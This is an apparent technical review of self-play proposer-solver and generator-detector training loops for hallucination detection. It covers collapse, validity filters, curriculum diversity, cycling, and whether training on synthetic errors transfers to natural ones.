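Most fabrication and detection loops have run for only two or three rounds, too few to show whether they would eventually stop working. Researchers have run a related loop for longer and under tighter control, in which a *proposer* writes problems and a *solver* tries to solve them. The proposer resembles a generator because it earns more reward for problems the solver finds hard, and the solver resembles a detector because it learns from whatever its opponent writes. Although the proposer is not meant to write anything false, its problems can be faulty, for example because a condition is missing, and a faulty problem can do much the same damage as a true statement labelled "hallucinated".

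Most of these studies build on two systems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes and solves coding tasks, and a computer runs the programs to check the answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has no outside check. Its proposer writes mathematics problems in ordinary language, its solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If a share s of the answers match the label, the proposer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, which is highest when s is one half. The proposer loses some of this reward if many problems in the same batch have similar wording.

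### Training with and without a filter

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) tested whether a self-play loop's survival depends more on the reward or on which problems enter the training data. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles for up to 700 training steps.

In the first task, the proposer writes a Python function with an input, and the solver predicts what it prints. Some programs crash, and others print something different each time, for instance because they list the members of a set in no fixed order. A filter runs every program twice and keeps only those that run without crashing and print the same output both times. The filter corresponds to the validity check in a fabrication loop.

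The second task uses a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, with x = 3 and y = 4, ADD(x, MUL(y, y)) gives 19. The model's earlier training did not include this language. A working expression always has exactly one answer, so the filter only has to remove expressions that fail, such as those that divide by zero.

Each role's reward is either *grounded* in the computer's output or *intrinsic*, meaning it depends only on what the model produces. A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the computer's output. An intrinsic solver gives 16 answers, and each answer earns the fraction of the 16 that agree with it. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts, measured against either the computer's output or the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations.

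| Proposer | Solver | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, miniature language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 63% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

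On the Python task, every version with the filter learned, even the one in which neither reward used the right answer. Without the filter, all versions fell below 1%, even when both rewards used the right answer. Separate tests of predicting inputs and writing code showed the same difference.

In the miniature language, the two grounded solvers stayed close to their starting scores without the filter, given that a score on 150 test items is uncertain by about eight points either way. In Python, removing the filter caused collapse whatever the reward. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to programs with unstable output, which fill the Python training data when there is no filter. A reward for matching one particular run of such a program teaches the solver very little. The miniature language has no such programs. An expression that fails has no answer to match, so presumably all 16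 attempts earn zero and provide GRPO with no training signal.

### How a solver learns to agree with itself

The intrinsic solvers failed in both tasks for a different reason. Their reward favored the most common answer, even when it was wrong. Suppose that ten of the 16 answers to a problem are "7", which is wrong, and six are "9", which is right. Each "7" gets a reward of 10/16 and each "9" gets 6/16. GRPO then gives the wrong answers an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29, so the next group will probably contain more "7"s. Once all 16 answers are "7", every reward is 1, every advantage is zero, and the solver stops learning.

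Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. In Python without the filter, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver agreed with itself almost perfectly but was almost always wrong. They call the collapse irreversible, which the vanishing updates give good reason to expect, but they did not test whether turning the filter back on would help a collapsed model recover.

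In Python, with an intrinsic solver and the filter off, training collapsed in fewer steps with a grounded proposer, which has access to the truth, than with an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They argue that a grounded proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, on which a solver can reach a consensus most easily, and nothing in the solver's own reward makes that consensus correct. With the filter on, the grounded proposer and intrinsic solver reached 67%.

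The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the evidence for the filter's effect. In the miniature language, the run with the grounded proposer finished at 38% and the run with the intrinsic proposer at 18%, so grounding seems to have helped there. The paper's explanation is also hard to reconcile with its claim elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, not clean ones.

Fabrication and detection loops also depend on a filter, at least on the generator's side. Without validity checks, the generator that Yang and colleagues trained stopped writing false statements. It is fairly safe to infer that a detector trained on its output would collapse too. The drift towards agreement is harder to apply to these loops, because it requires a reward for agreement and most detectors are rewarded for matching a label. The closest case is MARCH, which rewards a writer and a checker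 with shared weights for reaching the same numbers, and its developers report no such collapse. No one has tested the paradox in a fabrication loop.

### How much bad data a loop tolerates

Real validity checks are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of failing Python programs through, with both rewards intrinsic. Admitting 5% of the failing programs raised the gap between agreement and accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% were admitted, but it was 0.4% at 40%.

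Even then, a broader average over several kinds of test was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, so that average alone would not have revealed the collapse.

These percentages are shares of the failing programs, not of the training data. If half the proposer's programs failed, admitting 20% of the failures would make failing programs about 17% of the training data, and admitting 40% would make them 29%. Earlier work that Pu and colleagues cite found that training on a fixed set of problems still works quite well with up to 15% wrong labels. A self-play loop has an additional weakness, because bad problems also change what the proposer writes next.

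The damage can take a long time to appear. In one run, the filter removed every failing program for 150 steps, then began letting 5% of them through. Accuracy kept pace with the fully filtered run until step 400, but by step 450 it had fallen to 42.0%, compared with 67.4% in the fully filtered run. This is odd because the same 5% leak did almost no harm when it was there from the start. Single runs may vary a lot, in which case the exact thresholds are not very reliable.

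The comparison is still worrying for hallucination loops. Yang and colleagues checked only a few answers by hand, and the results are consistent with up to 40% of the labels being wrong. However, their detector doesn't have an intrinsic reward and may tolerate more noise than Pu's solver.

Training also stalled with a perfect filter. The fully grounded Python run learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until step 440 while it reused stored problems, and then hardly at all. By the late stages of the fully filtered version with intrinsic rewards, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the training data. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited ability to find new problems of suitable difficulty. The model keeps what it has learned, so this is a stall rather than a collapse. The shrinking gains in *Hallucination Self-Play* look similar, but nobody has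 measured whether its generator was running out of usable errors.

### What happened to R-Zero over ten rounds

R-Zero has no code executor to run its problems. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained it for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions*. Its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten, well below the untrained model's score.

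GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judged samples of 200 questions. In round one, 76.5% were valid. By round five only 39.5% were, and the rest had missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions. R-Zero also selects its training questions, keeping those on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree. This lowered the share of valid questions further, because a solver's answers often disagree when a question has no proper answer. Only 27.6% of the selected questions in round five were valid, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as a valid one. False labels collect among the hardest examples of a fabrication loop in much the same way.

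To test whether the invalid questions did harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the base model on two versions of a question set. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first version, and in the second GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The model reached 46.5% after training on the first version and 49.9% after training on the second. Training on the flawed version barely improved the model, even though more than half of its questions were valid.

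The labels also became less accurate. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* cites a drop in label accuracy from 79% to 63% for R-Zero and from 72% to 61% over three rounds for VisPlay, a similar system for images. By the end of the ten-round run, the solver's most common answer was right on only 2% of the valid questions, so even a valid question usually trained the solver on a wrong answer.

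The proposed remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to answer "invalid" when a question is faulty. These verdicts then help set the proposer's reward and filter the training questions. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others and rejects it if any is essentially the same task. R-Quest reached its best result, 51.9%, in round ten. Removing the validity verdicts made it collapse in the later rounds, while removing the comparisons caused only a mild decline that left it above the base model. Invalid questions therefore seem to have been a more serious problem than repeated ones.

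R-Quest relied on an outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to label the examples that taught the solver to recognise faulty questions. These examples make up a tenth of the training data in every later round. A hallucination loop could use a small set of human-checked errors in a similar way, but nobody has tried this.

### Different wording, same problem

A solver can learn nothing new from a valid question if it can already answer a similar one. For example, one question might ask how many chickens and rabbits are on a farm if there are 20 animals with 56 legs in total. Another might ask how many motorcycles and cars are in a car park if there are 20 vehicles with 56 wheels in total. The questions share few words, but a solver that can answer one can answer the other because both need the same calculation.

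*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a *diversity illusion* in R-Zero, in which the penalty for repetition fell during training while actual repetition rose. The penalty compares only the wording of questions within the current batch. GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions equivalent to one of their closest matches from earlier rounds, and this share later rose to 84%. In the paper's tests, R-Zero's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five, about the same as the base model's score before training.

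The penalty fails partly because it equals the share of the batch that has similar wording. If 40% of a batch were the same task in nearly the same words, each of those questions would lose 0.40. But if the comparison split them into 22 equal groups, each would lose only 0.018. Li, Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero's method split the most common type of question in round five into 22 groups.

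R-Diverse translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names and compares the programs, so the farm and car park questions look alike. It also stores the questions from earlier rounds, penalises new ones that resemble them, and mixes some old ones back into the solver's training. The score rose through all five rounds to 52.6%. Removing both the penalty and the old questions lowered the score by 3.0 points, removing only the old questions lowered it by 1.4, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1.

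*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) uses a simpler memory. The system sorts problems into 128 topic groups and rewards the proposer more for problems in groups it has rarely visited in the current and earlier rounds. It scored 4.0 points higher than R-Zero on one set of competition problems and 3.7 points higher on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. The groups come from an existing collection of human-written problems, so this system also depends on outside data.

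Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that nearly all of the proposer's loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds, sooner than the scores suggest. The average question became too easy to pass R-Zero's own difficulty filter. Two common measures, a count of repeated phrases and a count of questions far in meaning from all earlier ones, stayed flat throughout. A measure of the effective number of question types did show the change.

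Their remedy is crude but takes little compute. For each batch, the program blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's words and word parts, except a few it needs for formatting. The proposer can't settle on one template because some of the template's words will be blocked in the next batch.

The table gives average mathematics scores for these remedies. Two groups of researchers report scores from their best round, which may inflate their results slightly, and the tests differ between papers, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

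| Remedy | Model size | Score used | R-Zero | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | 4 billion | Best of five rounds | 49.1 | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse, rerun by Li, Huang and colleagues | 4 billion | Best of five rounds | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| R-Quest | 4 billion | Best of five rounds | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| Blocking 15% of words | 4 billion | Fifth round | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Blocking 25% of words | 4 billion | Fifth round | 38.3 | 36.5 |
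| Blocking 25% of words | 8 billion | Fifth round | 39.4 | 43.8 |

R-Diverse's lead shrank from 3.5 points to 0.7 when another group ran it, which suggests that its benefit depends heavily on the set-up. Judging by the spread between runs, the 4.4-point gain from blocking words on the larger model is uncertain by at least three points either way, but a second experiment also supports it. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from each version, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a fresh model on each set. The model trained on the more varied questions scored 41.3%, and the one trained on R-Zero's scored 38.2%.

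More variety didn't always help. Blocking 25% of words also made the smaller model's questions more varied, but its solver did worse. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, repetition fell further but scores also dropped, perhaps because the stricter rule also rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

Variety did not keep the labels accurate either. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, the solver learned from the answer the proposer stated, much as a detector learns from a label based on the generator's instructions. Between 56% and 81% of these answers were correct in the first round, depending on the version, but only about 32% to 39% were correct by the last round, with or without blocked words.

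A decline after three rounds isn't inevitable. *MM-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for images and text, was still improving after its fifth round.

No study of a fabrication loop has tracked the variety of the generator's errors from round to round, so the claim that variety gradually declines is an inference. The closest direct observation comes from *Hide and Seek Game*, where a generator trained against a fixed rater relied on one kind of obvious mistake. The reward in *Hallucination Self-Play* does not discourage repetition, so a generator could earn it by making the same kind of error every time, such as inventing a new surname. Counting repeated words would reveal little of this repetition, because the surnames would differ.

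### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that a loop can keep improving only if each round's data contains more structure that the model can learn, and that more or harder data alone is not enough.

They measure this with *epiplexity*, a recent quantity from information theory. A model pays a cost in bits for each piece of text, which is higher the less it expected that text. The estimate adds up what the model paid when it first met each piece during training and subtracts what the trained model would pay for the same pieces:

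learnable information ≈ total cost at first sight − total cost after training

The next table uses invented costs for three batches of text.

| Material | Cost at first sight | Cost after training | Learnable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, repeated | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 bits |
| Random digits | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 bits |
| Problems that share an unfamiliar method | 10, 7, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 10 bits |

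Random digits are as hard to predict as anything can be, but a model can't learn anything from them. The result also depends on what the model already knows. Once it has learned the method, the third row becomes like the first, and the model can learn almost nothing more from the same problems.

A closed self-play loop adds no facts from outside, but Liu and colleagues argue that a model with limited computing power can still learn by working out what its existing knowledge implies. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a proposer can use little computation to write problems from which a solver has much to learn. If the problems are too much harder to solve than to write, however, they look like random digits to the solver.

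In a small experiment with the coding tasks from *Absolute Zero*, Liu and colleagues found that learnable information fluctuated sharply over repeated rounds rather than rising steadily. Tasks that involved writing a program from examples of its inputs and outputs contained much more learnable information than tasks that involved predicting an output. Larger solvers at first extracted more from the same data and then less, which the researchers attributed to memorisation.

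The researchers recommend passing the solver's improvements back to the proposer and the checker, increasing the model's capacity as training continues, and having the loop search for new material. They did not build and run such a system, so their experiments support their explanation of the problem more than their proposed fixes. They also acknowledge that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated, and that some of what it measures may be useless for the task.

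For hallucination detection, the third recommendation is the easiest to follow, since every new document brings in facts that the models did not write. *Hallucination Self-Play* took all its passages from one collection of Wikipedia questions. Its gains shrank from round to round, which is consistent with this argument but also with a buildup of wrong labels. Nobody has measured learnable information in a fabrication loop. The argument also doesn't explain why the detector fell to 73.6 with a static generator instead of levelling off.

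### Two opponents that chase each other

The two models can also keep changing without improving overall. For example, a generator might write two kinds of error, wrong dates and invented names, while the detector can focus on only one kind at a time. The detector catches 90% of the kind it focuses on and 10% of the other. It starts by focusing on names, and each model trains only against the other's latest version.

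| Round | Generator switches to | Caught before the detector retrains | Detector switches to | Caught afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong dates | 10% | Dates | 90% |
| 2 | Invented names | 10% | Names | 90% |
| 3 | Wrong dates | 10% | Dates | 90% |

Round three repeats round one, even though both models appear to succeed in every round. In each round, the generator raises its fooling rate from 10% to 90%, and the detector then brings it back down. On a fixed test with equal numbers of each type of error, the detector would score 50% after every round.

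The game has a stable point, but only if both sides mix. Let the detector attend to dates a share q of the time. Then it catches:

wrong dates: 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

invented names: 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

If q is above one half, the detector catches invented names less often than wrong dates, and if q is below one half, it catches wrong dates less often. At exactly one half, it catches 50% of either kind, so the generator gains nothing by switching. The same calculation for the generator gives an even mix of the two errors, and the detector then gains nothing by favoring either kind. This pair of strategies is the *mixed equilibrium*. The detector's worst-case catch rate is now 50% instead of 10%.

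Training on the latest batch alone pushes both sides away from this point, because that batch contains only one kind of error. Adding old examples restores the mix. This helps even more if the detector can learn to catch both kinds while losing some accuracy, as it probably can in practice. Suppose it could catch 70% of each. Training on a batch of only wrong dates would undo this broader skill, because a detector specialised in dates would catch 90% of them. On an archive with equal numbers of both kinds, a specialised detector would catch only 50% of the errors, so training would favour the broader skill. The generator could then no longer escape detection by returning to its previous kind of error. It would have to find a third kind, which would give the detector something new to learn.

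Game-playing programs use the same idea when they train against a mixture of earlier opponents, which Dineen and colleagues credit with reducing cycles. R-Diverse benefits from replaying old questions, which is consistent with this effect, although Li, He and colleagues attribute the benefit to less forgetting. They also found that R-Zero returns to old questions, but this repetition doesn't necessarily mean that the two sides are chasing each other.

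Nobody has reported a cycle in a fabrication and detection loop, and one would be hard to recognise in two or three rounds. Researchers could look for one by testing every saved detector against every saved generator. In a cycle, the newest detector would do badly against some older generators. Prover-verifier games already keep the solutions from all earlier rounds, and their later verifiers were generally harder to deceive. But keeping earlier examples doesn't guarantee that a detector won't get worse. The accuracy of Chen and colleagues' critic fell to 72.0% even though its training data still included the first round's examples.

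## Whether practice on deliberate errors helps with natural ones

Even a loop that runs smoothly can train the detector for the wrong task, because the generator is rewarded for any error the detector misses, whether or not a model would make that error by accident. For example, a model might read that the museum lets children under twelve in free and write by mistake that twelve-year-olds enter free. A generator might instead learn to name an invented architect in every answer because the detector overlooks them. The detector would then get better at catching invented architects, which ordinary models may seldom write, but not at catching the mistake about age.

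The safeguards in *Hallucination Self-Play* don't stop the generator's errors from drifting away from natural ones. They test whether an answer is false, not whether it is a likely mistake, and they favour wrong final answers and invented names. Yang and colleagues' detector still improved on natural errors in RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, so any drift over one to three rounds did not cancel the benefit, though it could in a longer run.

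In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) studied theoretically how classifiers trained on artificial examples perform on real ones when the same rule labels both. A classifier with low error on the artificial examples will also have low error on the real ones if the artificial examples cover everything that occurs in reality and are not too rare where real cases are common. If they leave some real cases out, a flexible enough classifier can be nearly perfect on the artificial data and wrong on almost all the omitted cases, and no amount of further artificial data would reveal the problem.

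Odunlami and colleagues built such a classifier with photographs of bears and big cats and artificial copies from four image generators. It misclassified at most 0.5% of the copies but 99.25% of the photographs. To get this result, they had to train it on real photographs with the wrong labels, which would not happen by accident. They also trained 90 ordinary networks on the copies alone. Across these networks, error rates on the copies and the photographs rose and fell together, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92 for one image generator.

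Ordinary training is therefore much safer than the worst case, but an adversarial generator keeps changing the training examples. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the artificial examples away from the real ones. When this removed one of the two classes from the training data, accuracy on real points fell to chance almost immediately. When both classes remained, accuracy in the typical run stayed well above chance even after the artificial and real points no longer overlapped, although results varied widely. So a generator that stops producing one kind of error entirely may do more harm than one whose errors all become slightly unusual.

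### Where the errors in a test come from

*Mycelium* sorts hallucination tests by the origin of their errors.

| Origin | How the errors arise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A model does its usual task, and people find the mistakes | RAGTruth |
| Semi-natural | A model makes its own mistakes, under conditions chosen to cause them | PsiloQA, which withholds the text needed to answer a question |
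| Synthetic | A person or program creates the errors | HaluEval, which generates false answers and filters them |

A self-play generator produces synthetic errors. *Mycelium* doesn't measure how well scores on one kind of test predict scores on another. Its only experiment compares ways of scoring the words a detector marks. Running a few dozen detectors on all three kinds of test would show how well the scores predict each other, much as testing 90 networks did for images.

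Studies in neighbouring fields have made smaller comparisons, with mixed results. *HalOmi* (2023), a study of machine translation, compared detection methods on natural mistakes and on mistakes from a deliberately disturbed model, and found that conclusions from the disturbed model would probably not hold for natural mistakes. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector on false details planted in restored images. Its ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 50, was 91 for planted details that conflicted with the input, 77 for those compatible with it, and 73 for the output of real restoration programs. The detector kept most of its skill on real output, and its score on the harder planted errors predicted that performance much better than its score on the easier ones did.

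Planted errors can also be simpler than natural ones. *HAD* (2025) trains detectors largely on synthetic hallucinations and allows only one false passage per text, whereas real outputs often contain several that overlap.

Both deliberate and accidental errors have been used to train models that repair software. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, had an AI agent plant bugs in working machine-learning projects and trained a nine-billion-parameter model to repair them. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported on GitHub, rose from 24% to 33%. Sonwane, White and Lee (2025), in *BugPilot*, instead asked agents to add a feature to a program and kept the cases where they broke something by accident. Training on about 1,200 of these bugs gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 from other collections. So practice on deliberate bugs helps with real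 ones, but models seem to learn more per example from accidental bugs. Neither result measures false alarms, because a repair agent starts with code that is known to be broken.

A hallucination loop could use the second approach by training the generator to write questions that cause an ordinary model to make mistakes, instead of writing the mistakes itself. The errors would then be semi-natural. But the trainer would no longer know in advance which answers were meant to be false, so the labels would depend even more on the validity check.

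### Planted errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* provides the most direct evidence about text. Its developers listed 205 narrow types of error that someone reviewing a scientific paper might make, such as giving the wrong year for a citation. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, rewrote sentences from real reviews to contain these errors, then checked that each rewrite had changed the meaning. The developers trained detectors on the results.

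The detectors' performance did not depend much on which model had planted the errors. When Mistral-Small-3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B did the rewriting instead, the largest detector's F1 on whole reviews changed by two points at most. This is stronger evidence than a result from a single pair of models, but all three generators followed the same procedure and list of error types, whereas an adversarial generator can invent new types.

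An older study, *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024), suggests that the procedure matters. It trained detectors on errors from six models. Average F1 was 93.8 when each detector trained on errors from one model, and 91.2 when it trained on a mixture of the same size. The paper concludes that different models make quite different errors. Detectors also did slightly worse on error patterns they had not trained on.

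The more important test in *HalluPeer* used natural errors. Two experts read 1,161 real reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 with a genuine error. The fine-tuned detectors had trained only on planted errors in reviews from another conference. Precision in the next table is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Faulty reviews flagged, of 20 | Sound reviews flagged, of 1,141 | Precision |
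|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, after training | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 | 85% |

Training on planted errors helped both models detect real ones. Both flagged more of the faulty reviews and fewer of the sound ones, and simply flagging more or fewer reviews overall could not produce both changes. The gain in errors found is tiny, though. Qwen3-32B flagged 19 of the 20 faulty reviews before training and all 20 after, and a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. The drop in false alarms, from 29.5% of sound reviews to 22.1%, is the firmer result.

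Each test item is a whole review, so a flag on a faulty review counts as a success even if a sentence other than the faulty one triggered it. Since the detector flagged 22% of the sound reviews, it might have flagged about four of the 20 faulty ones for the wrong reason.

The trained detector correctly flagged 20 faulty reviews and wrongly flagged 252 others, so 93% of its flags were wrong. It could still save work for someone looking for errors, who would read about 14 flagged reviews for each faulty one, compared with 58 reviews without a detector. It would be useless as an automatic judge. Claude Opus 4.7 did far better without any training on planted errors.

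On a test with planted errors, the same detector had a precision of 87%. The results imply that about half the reviews in that test were faulty and that the detector flagged about 13% of the sound ones. Its false-alarm rate was therefore considerably higher on real reviews, but this explains little of the fall in precision. Fewer than one in fifty real reviews contained an error, so even with a false-alarm rate of 13%, precision would have been only 12%.

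Some false alarms occurred when a reviewer accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector flagged it. Planting errors in reviews does not teach a detector to distinguish the paper's exaggerations from the reviewer's.

*HalluPeer* gives limited support for the idea that practice on deliberate errors helps with accidental ones. Its accidental errors were human reviewers' mistakes, which may differ from a model's. The model that planted the deliberate errors also never trained against a detector, so there was no pressure for those errors to drift away from natural ones.

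### Error rates in the training data

Fine-tuned detectors also tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. Huang and Lane (2026) found this in *SHAM-Bench*, where they compared detectors trained in different ways on 6,461 examples from six human-labelled datasets. In PsiloQA, 96% of the training examples contain a hallucination, and a detector trained on it flags far too much when errors are rare. A detector trained on RAGTruth's summaries, which contain few false words, flags too little when errors are common.

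The table gives sentence-level F1. The older summaries come mostly from systems that predate large language models.

| Detector | Errors in its training data | RAGTruth, question answering | RAGTruth, summaries | Older summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth detector | Natural | 86.9 | 84.5 | 56.6 |
| PsiloQA detector | Semi-natural | 9.4 | 9.2 | 90.6 |
| MiniCheck, seven billion parameters | Synthetic | 46.6 | 73.0 | 87.5 |
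| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | Prompted only | 61.0 | 56.9 | 88.5 |
| Flagging nothing | | about 82 | about 77 | about 9 |

The last row is a calculation. Huang and Lane appear to average F1 over examples and give a detector a full score when it flags nothing in an error-free answer, so a detector that never flags anything scores well wherever most answers are sound. On RAGTruth's question answering, it would outscore every detector in the table except the one trained on RAGTruth, which scores only five points higher. These scores therefore depend heavily on whether how often a detector flags errors suits the test, and measure its ability to tell true statements from false ones much less.

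The comparison does not isolate the error rate as the cause, because the PsiloQA detector is also a much smaller model than the RAGTruth one and was trained on different questions and answers. Training one detector on the same errors at rates of 5%, 20% and 50% would settle whether the error rate is responsible.

If the finding holds, it matters for self-play, because these loops train detectors on a much higher proportion of errors than occurs in use. RADAR, DUEL and *Hallucination Self-Play* all use about as many false examples as true ones.

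Suppose a detector trained on an even mix gives each statement a probability of being false, and that these probabilities are accurate for the mix. If errors are rarer in use but otherwise the same, the true odds are:

true odds = odds on the even mix × (share of false statements ÷ share of true ones)

A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If 5% of statements in use are false, the true odds are 4 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21, a probability of 17%.

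| Score after training on an even mix | True chance if 20% are false | If 5% are false | If 1.7% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 17% | 7% |
| 95% | 83% | 50% | 25% |
| 99% | 96% | 84% | 63% |

The usual right-or-wrong reward encourages a detector to flag any statement that is more likely false than true in the training mix. If 5% of statements are false in actual use, the same rule would require a score of at least 95% before the detector flags a statement. This difference may partly explain why the reasoning detector in *Hallucination Self-Play* gained recall and lost precision.

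Huang and Lane advise preserving the expected error rate in the training data or modelling it explicitly. Preserving it would be wasteful in a loop, because at an error rate of 5%, a set of 10,000 examples would contain only 500 errors. An even mix would need fewer examples to provide as many errors, and a sample of ordinary answers could then be used to choose a stricter threshold. If the detector doesn't produce scores, it could be run several times on each answer, with the share of runs that flag the answer serving as its score. Neither adjustment helps if the detector has learned to recognise the wrong kinds of error.

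### A test for drift

To test whether an adversarial loop teaches a detector to catch natural errors, researchers would need answers from models that took no part in the training, with errors appearing as often as they normally occur. GPT-4 gave a faulty answer to about one in twenty of RAGTruth's questions. At that rate, 4,000 answers would include about 200 faulty ones, enough to measure a recall of 75% to within about six points. Two annotators would each have to read all 4,000 answers without seeing any detector's flags.

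They would also need to settle doubtful labels. In *SHAM-Bench*, GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked as false. A newer model, GPT-5.4, attributed 64% of these misses to mistakes in the human labels. Nobody checked its judgements, but even half that many label errors would be enough to hide a small gain from self-play.

The comparison should include the detector from before the loop, the detector after each round, and one trained for just as long on human labels. Each detector's threshold would be set on separate data so that it flags 2% of sound answers, and the measure would be the share of natural errors it catches at that threshold. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* recommends comparing detectors with naive classifiers that use only simple features of the training set. A classifier based on answer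 length, for example, would show how much of a detector's score is achievable without reading the document.

Measuring drift itself requires sorting errors by type. Annotators could take 200 valid errors from each round, mix them with natural errors, and classify them all without knowing their source. RAGTruth's four categories would be enough to start with. The figures below are invented.

| Type of error | Natural | Round 1 | Round 3 |
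|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious contradiction | 15% | 35% | 20% |
| Subtle contradiction | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Obvious unsupported addition | 35% | 35% | 70% |
| Subtle unsupported addition | 30% | 15% | 5% |

A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences from the natural column. It rises from 20 points in round one to 40 in round three, so this generator would be drifting, mainly towards obvious additions.

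Four categories are too coarse to catch every change. A generator might move from wrong opening hours to invented architects and stay in the same category. A classifier trained to tell the generator's errors from natural ones could detect this change, just as Odunlami and colleagues trained one to tell generated images from photographs. It might rely only on the generator's writing style, so it should also be tested on faithful answers written by the same two models. If it tells those apart equally well, it has found a difference between the models rather than between their errors.

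Distance alone would not prove harm, since those generated images trained useful classifiers even though they were easy to tell from photographs. The worrying result would be a detector that catches more of its own generator's errors each round, but no more natural ones, as the distance grows. If it also kept catching more natural errors, the unusual examples would be doing no harm and might even prepare it for future models' mistakes.
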